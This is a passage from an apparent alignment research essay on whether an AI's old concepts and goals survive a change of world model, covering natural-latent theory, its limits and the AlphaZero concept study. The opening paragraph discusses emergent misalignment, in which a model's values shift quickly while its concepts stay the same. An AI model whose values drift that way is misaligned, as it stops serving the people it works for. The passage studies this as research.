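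On this reading, the model fails the role test and passes the other two. Researchers could check this by fitting probes for harmfulness before and after the window. If both probes worked equally well and sorted the same cases in the same way, only the model's use of the concept would have changed. Its values would have changed quickly while its ontology stayed the same, so emergent misalignment would not be a crisis in De Blanc's sense, although the practical result is at least as bad.

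### The argument from natural latents

Some theorists think that a good new world model will usually contain the old concepts in some form. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell developed a theory of natural latents that gives conditions under which it must. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the temperature of a cup of tea.

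Suppose you take one sip from the top of the cup and another from the bottom. Call these observations X₁ and X₂. Temperature has two useful properties:

- Redundancy: either sip alone is enough to tell you the temperature.
- Mediation: once you know the temperature, one sip tells you nothing more about the other.

A latent with both properties is called natural. Let Λ be a concept in the old model that satisfies redundancy, and let Λ′ be all the latents in a new model that satisfies mediation. By redundancy, Λ is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ′, so these two functions are also independent given Λ′. But both functions equal Λ, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Λ is therefore fixed once Λ′ is known, which means the old concept is a function of the new ones.

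The result holds approximately when the conditions do. Standard inequalities from information theory give

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ′) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂)

The left side is how uncertain someone who knows the new model's latents would still be about the old concept. The right side adds up how much of the dependence between the observations the new model fails to explain and how uncertain the old concept remains after seeing each observation alone. If each of the three terms on the right is 0.01 bits, at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty remain.

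This result is encouraging for de Blanc's agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature. Many separate parts of the region reveal the temperature, and any model that explains why those parts agree must contain enough information to determine it. The agent could therefore recover its goal even if the new model has no entry labelled "temperature".

Unlike the appeal to smooth curves, this argument allows for an abrupt change. It supports gradualists because, if it is right, the old concepts can survive that change. But its conditions are demanding. Both models must assign approximately the same probabilities to the observations, which equal aggregate loss does not guarantee for rare cases. The old concept must also leave many independent traces. Temperature does, but a patient's free consent to an operation may leave only one, such as an honest answer to a single question. Many things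 people care about could be like this.

A trained network also may not contain latents that satisfy mediation. The theory describes agents with explicit probabilistic models, but a network can predict well using a collection of partial rules. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. That translation could be too complicated for a linear probe, or the model itself, to compute in practice. The concept would then survive in principle but fail the readout test.

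The guarantee also runs only from the new concepts to the old ones, and the new model may draw distinctions that the old one lacked. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated some of the network's concepts, and the study confirmed that people can understand and apply such concepts. This is some evidence that experts can learn a stronger system's concepts, at least in chess, but the study covered only a subset of AlphaZero's concepts, and the grandmasters had to be taught them.

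A correct translation may also preserve the wrong thing. The woman with hay fever can define her old category in her new terms, as "a viral infection or an allergic reaction that makes me sneeze". If she applied her old rule to that category, she would go on avoiding her father every May. She stops applying the rule to hay fever because she knows that its purpose was to protect him from infection. De Blanc's map and the theorem about natural latents both translate the category, but not the purpose of the rule.
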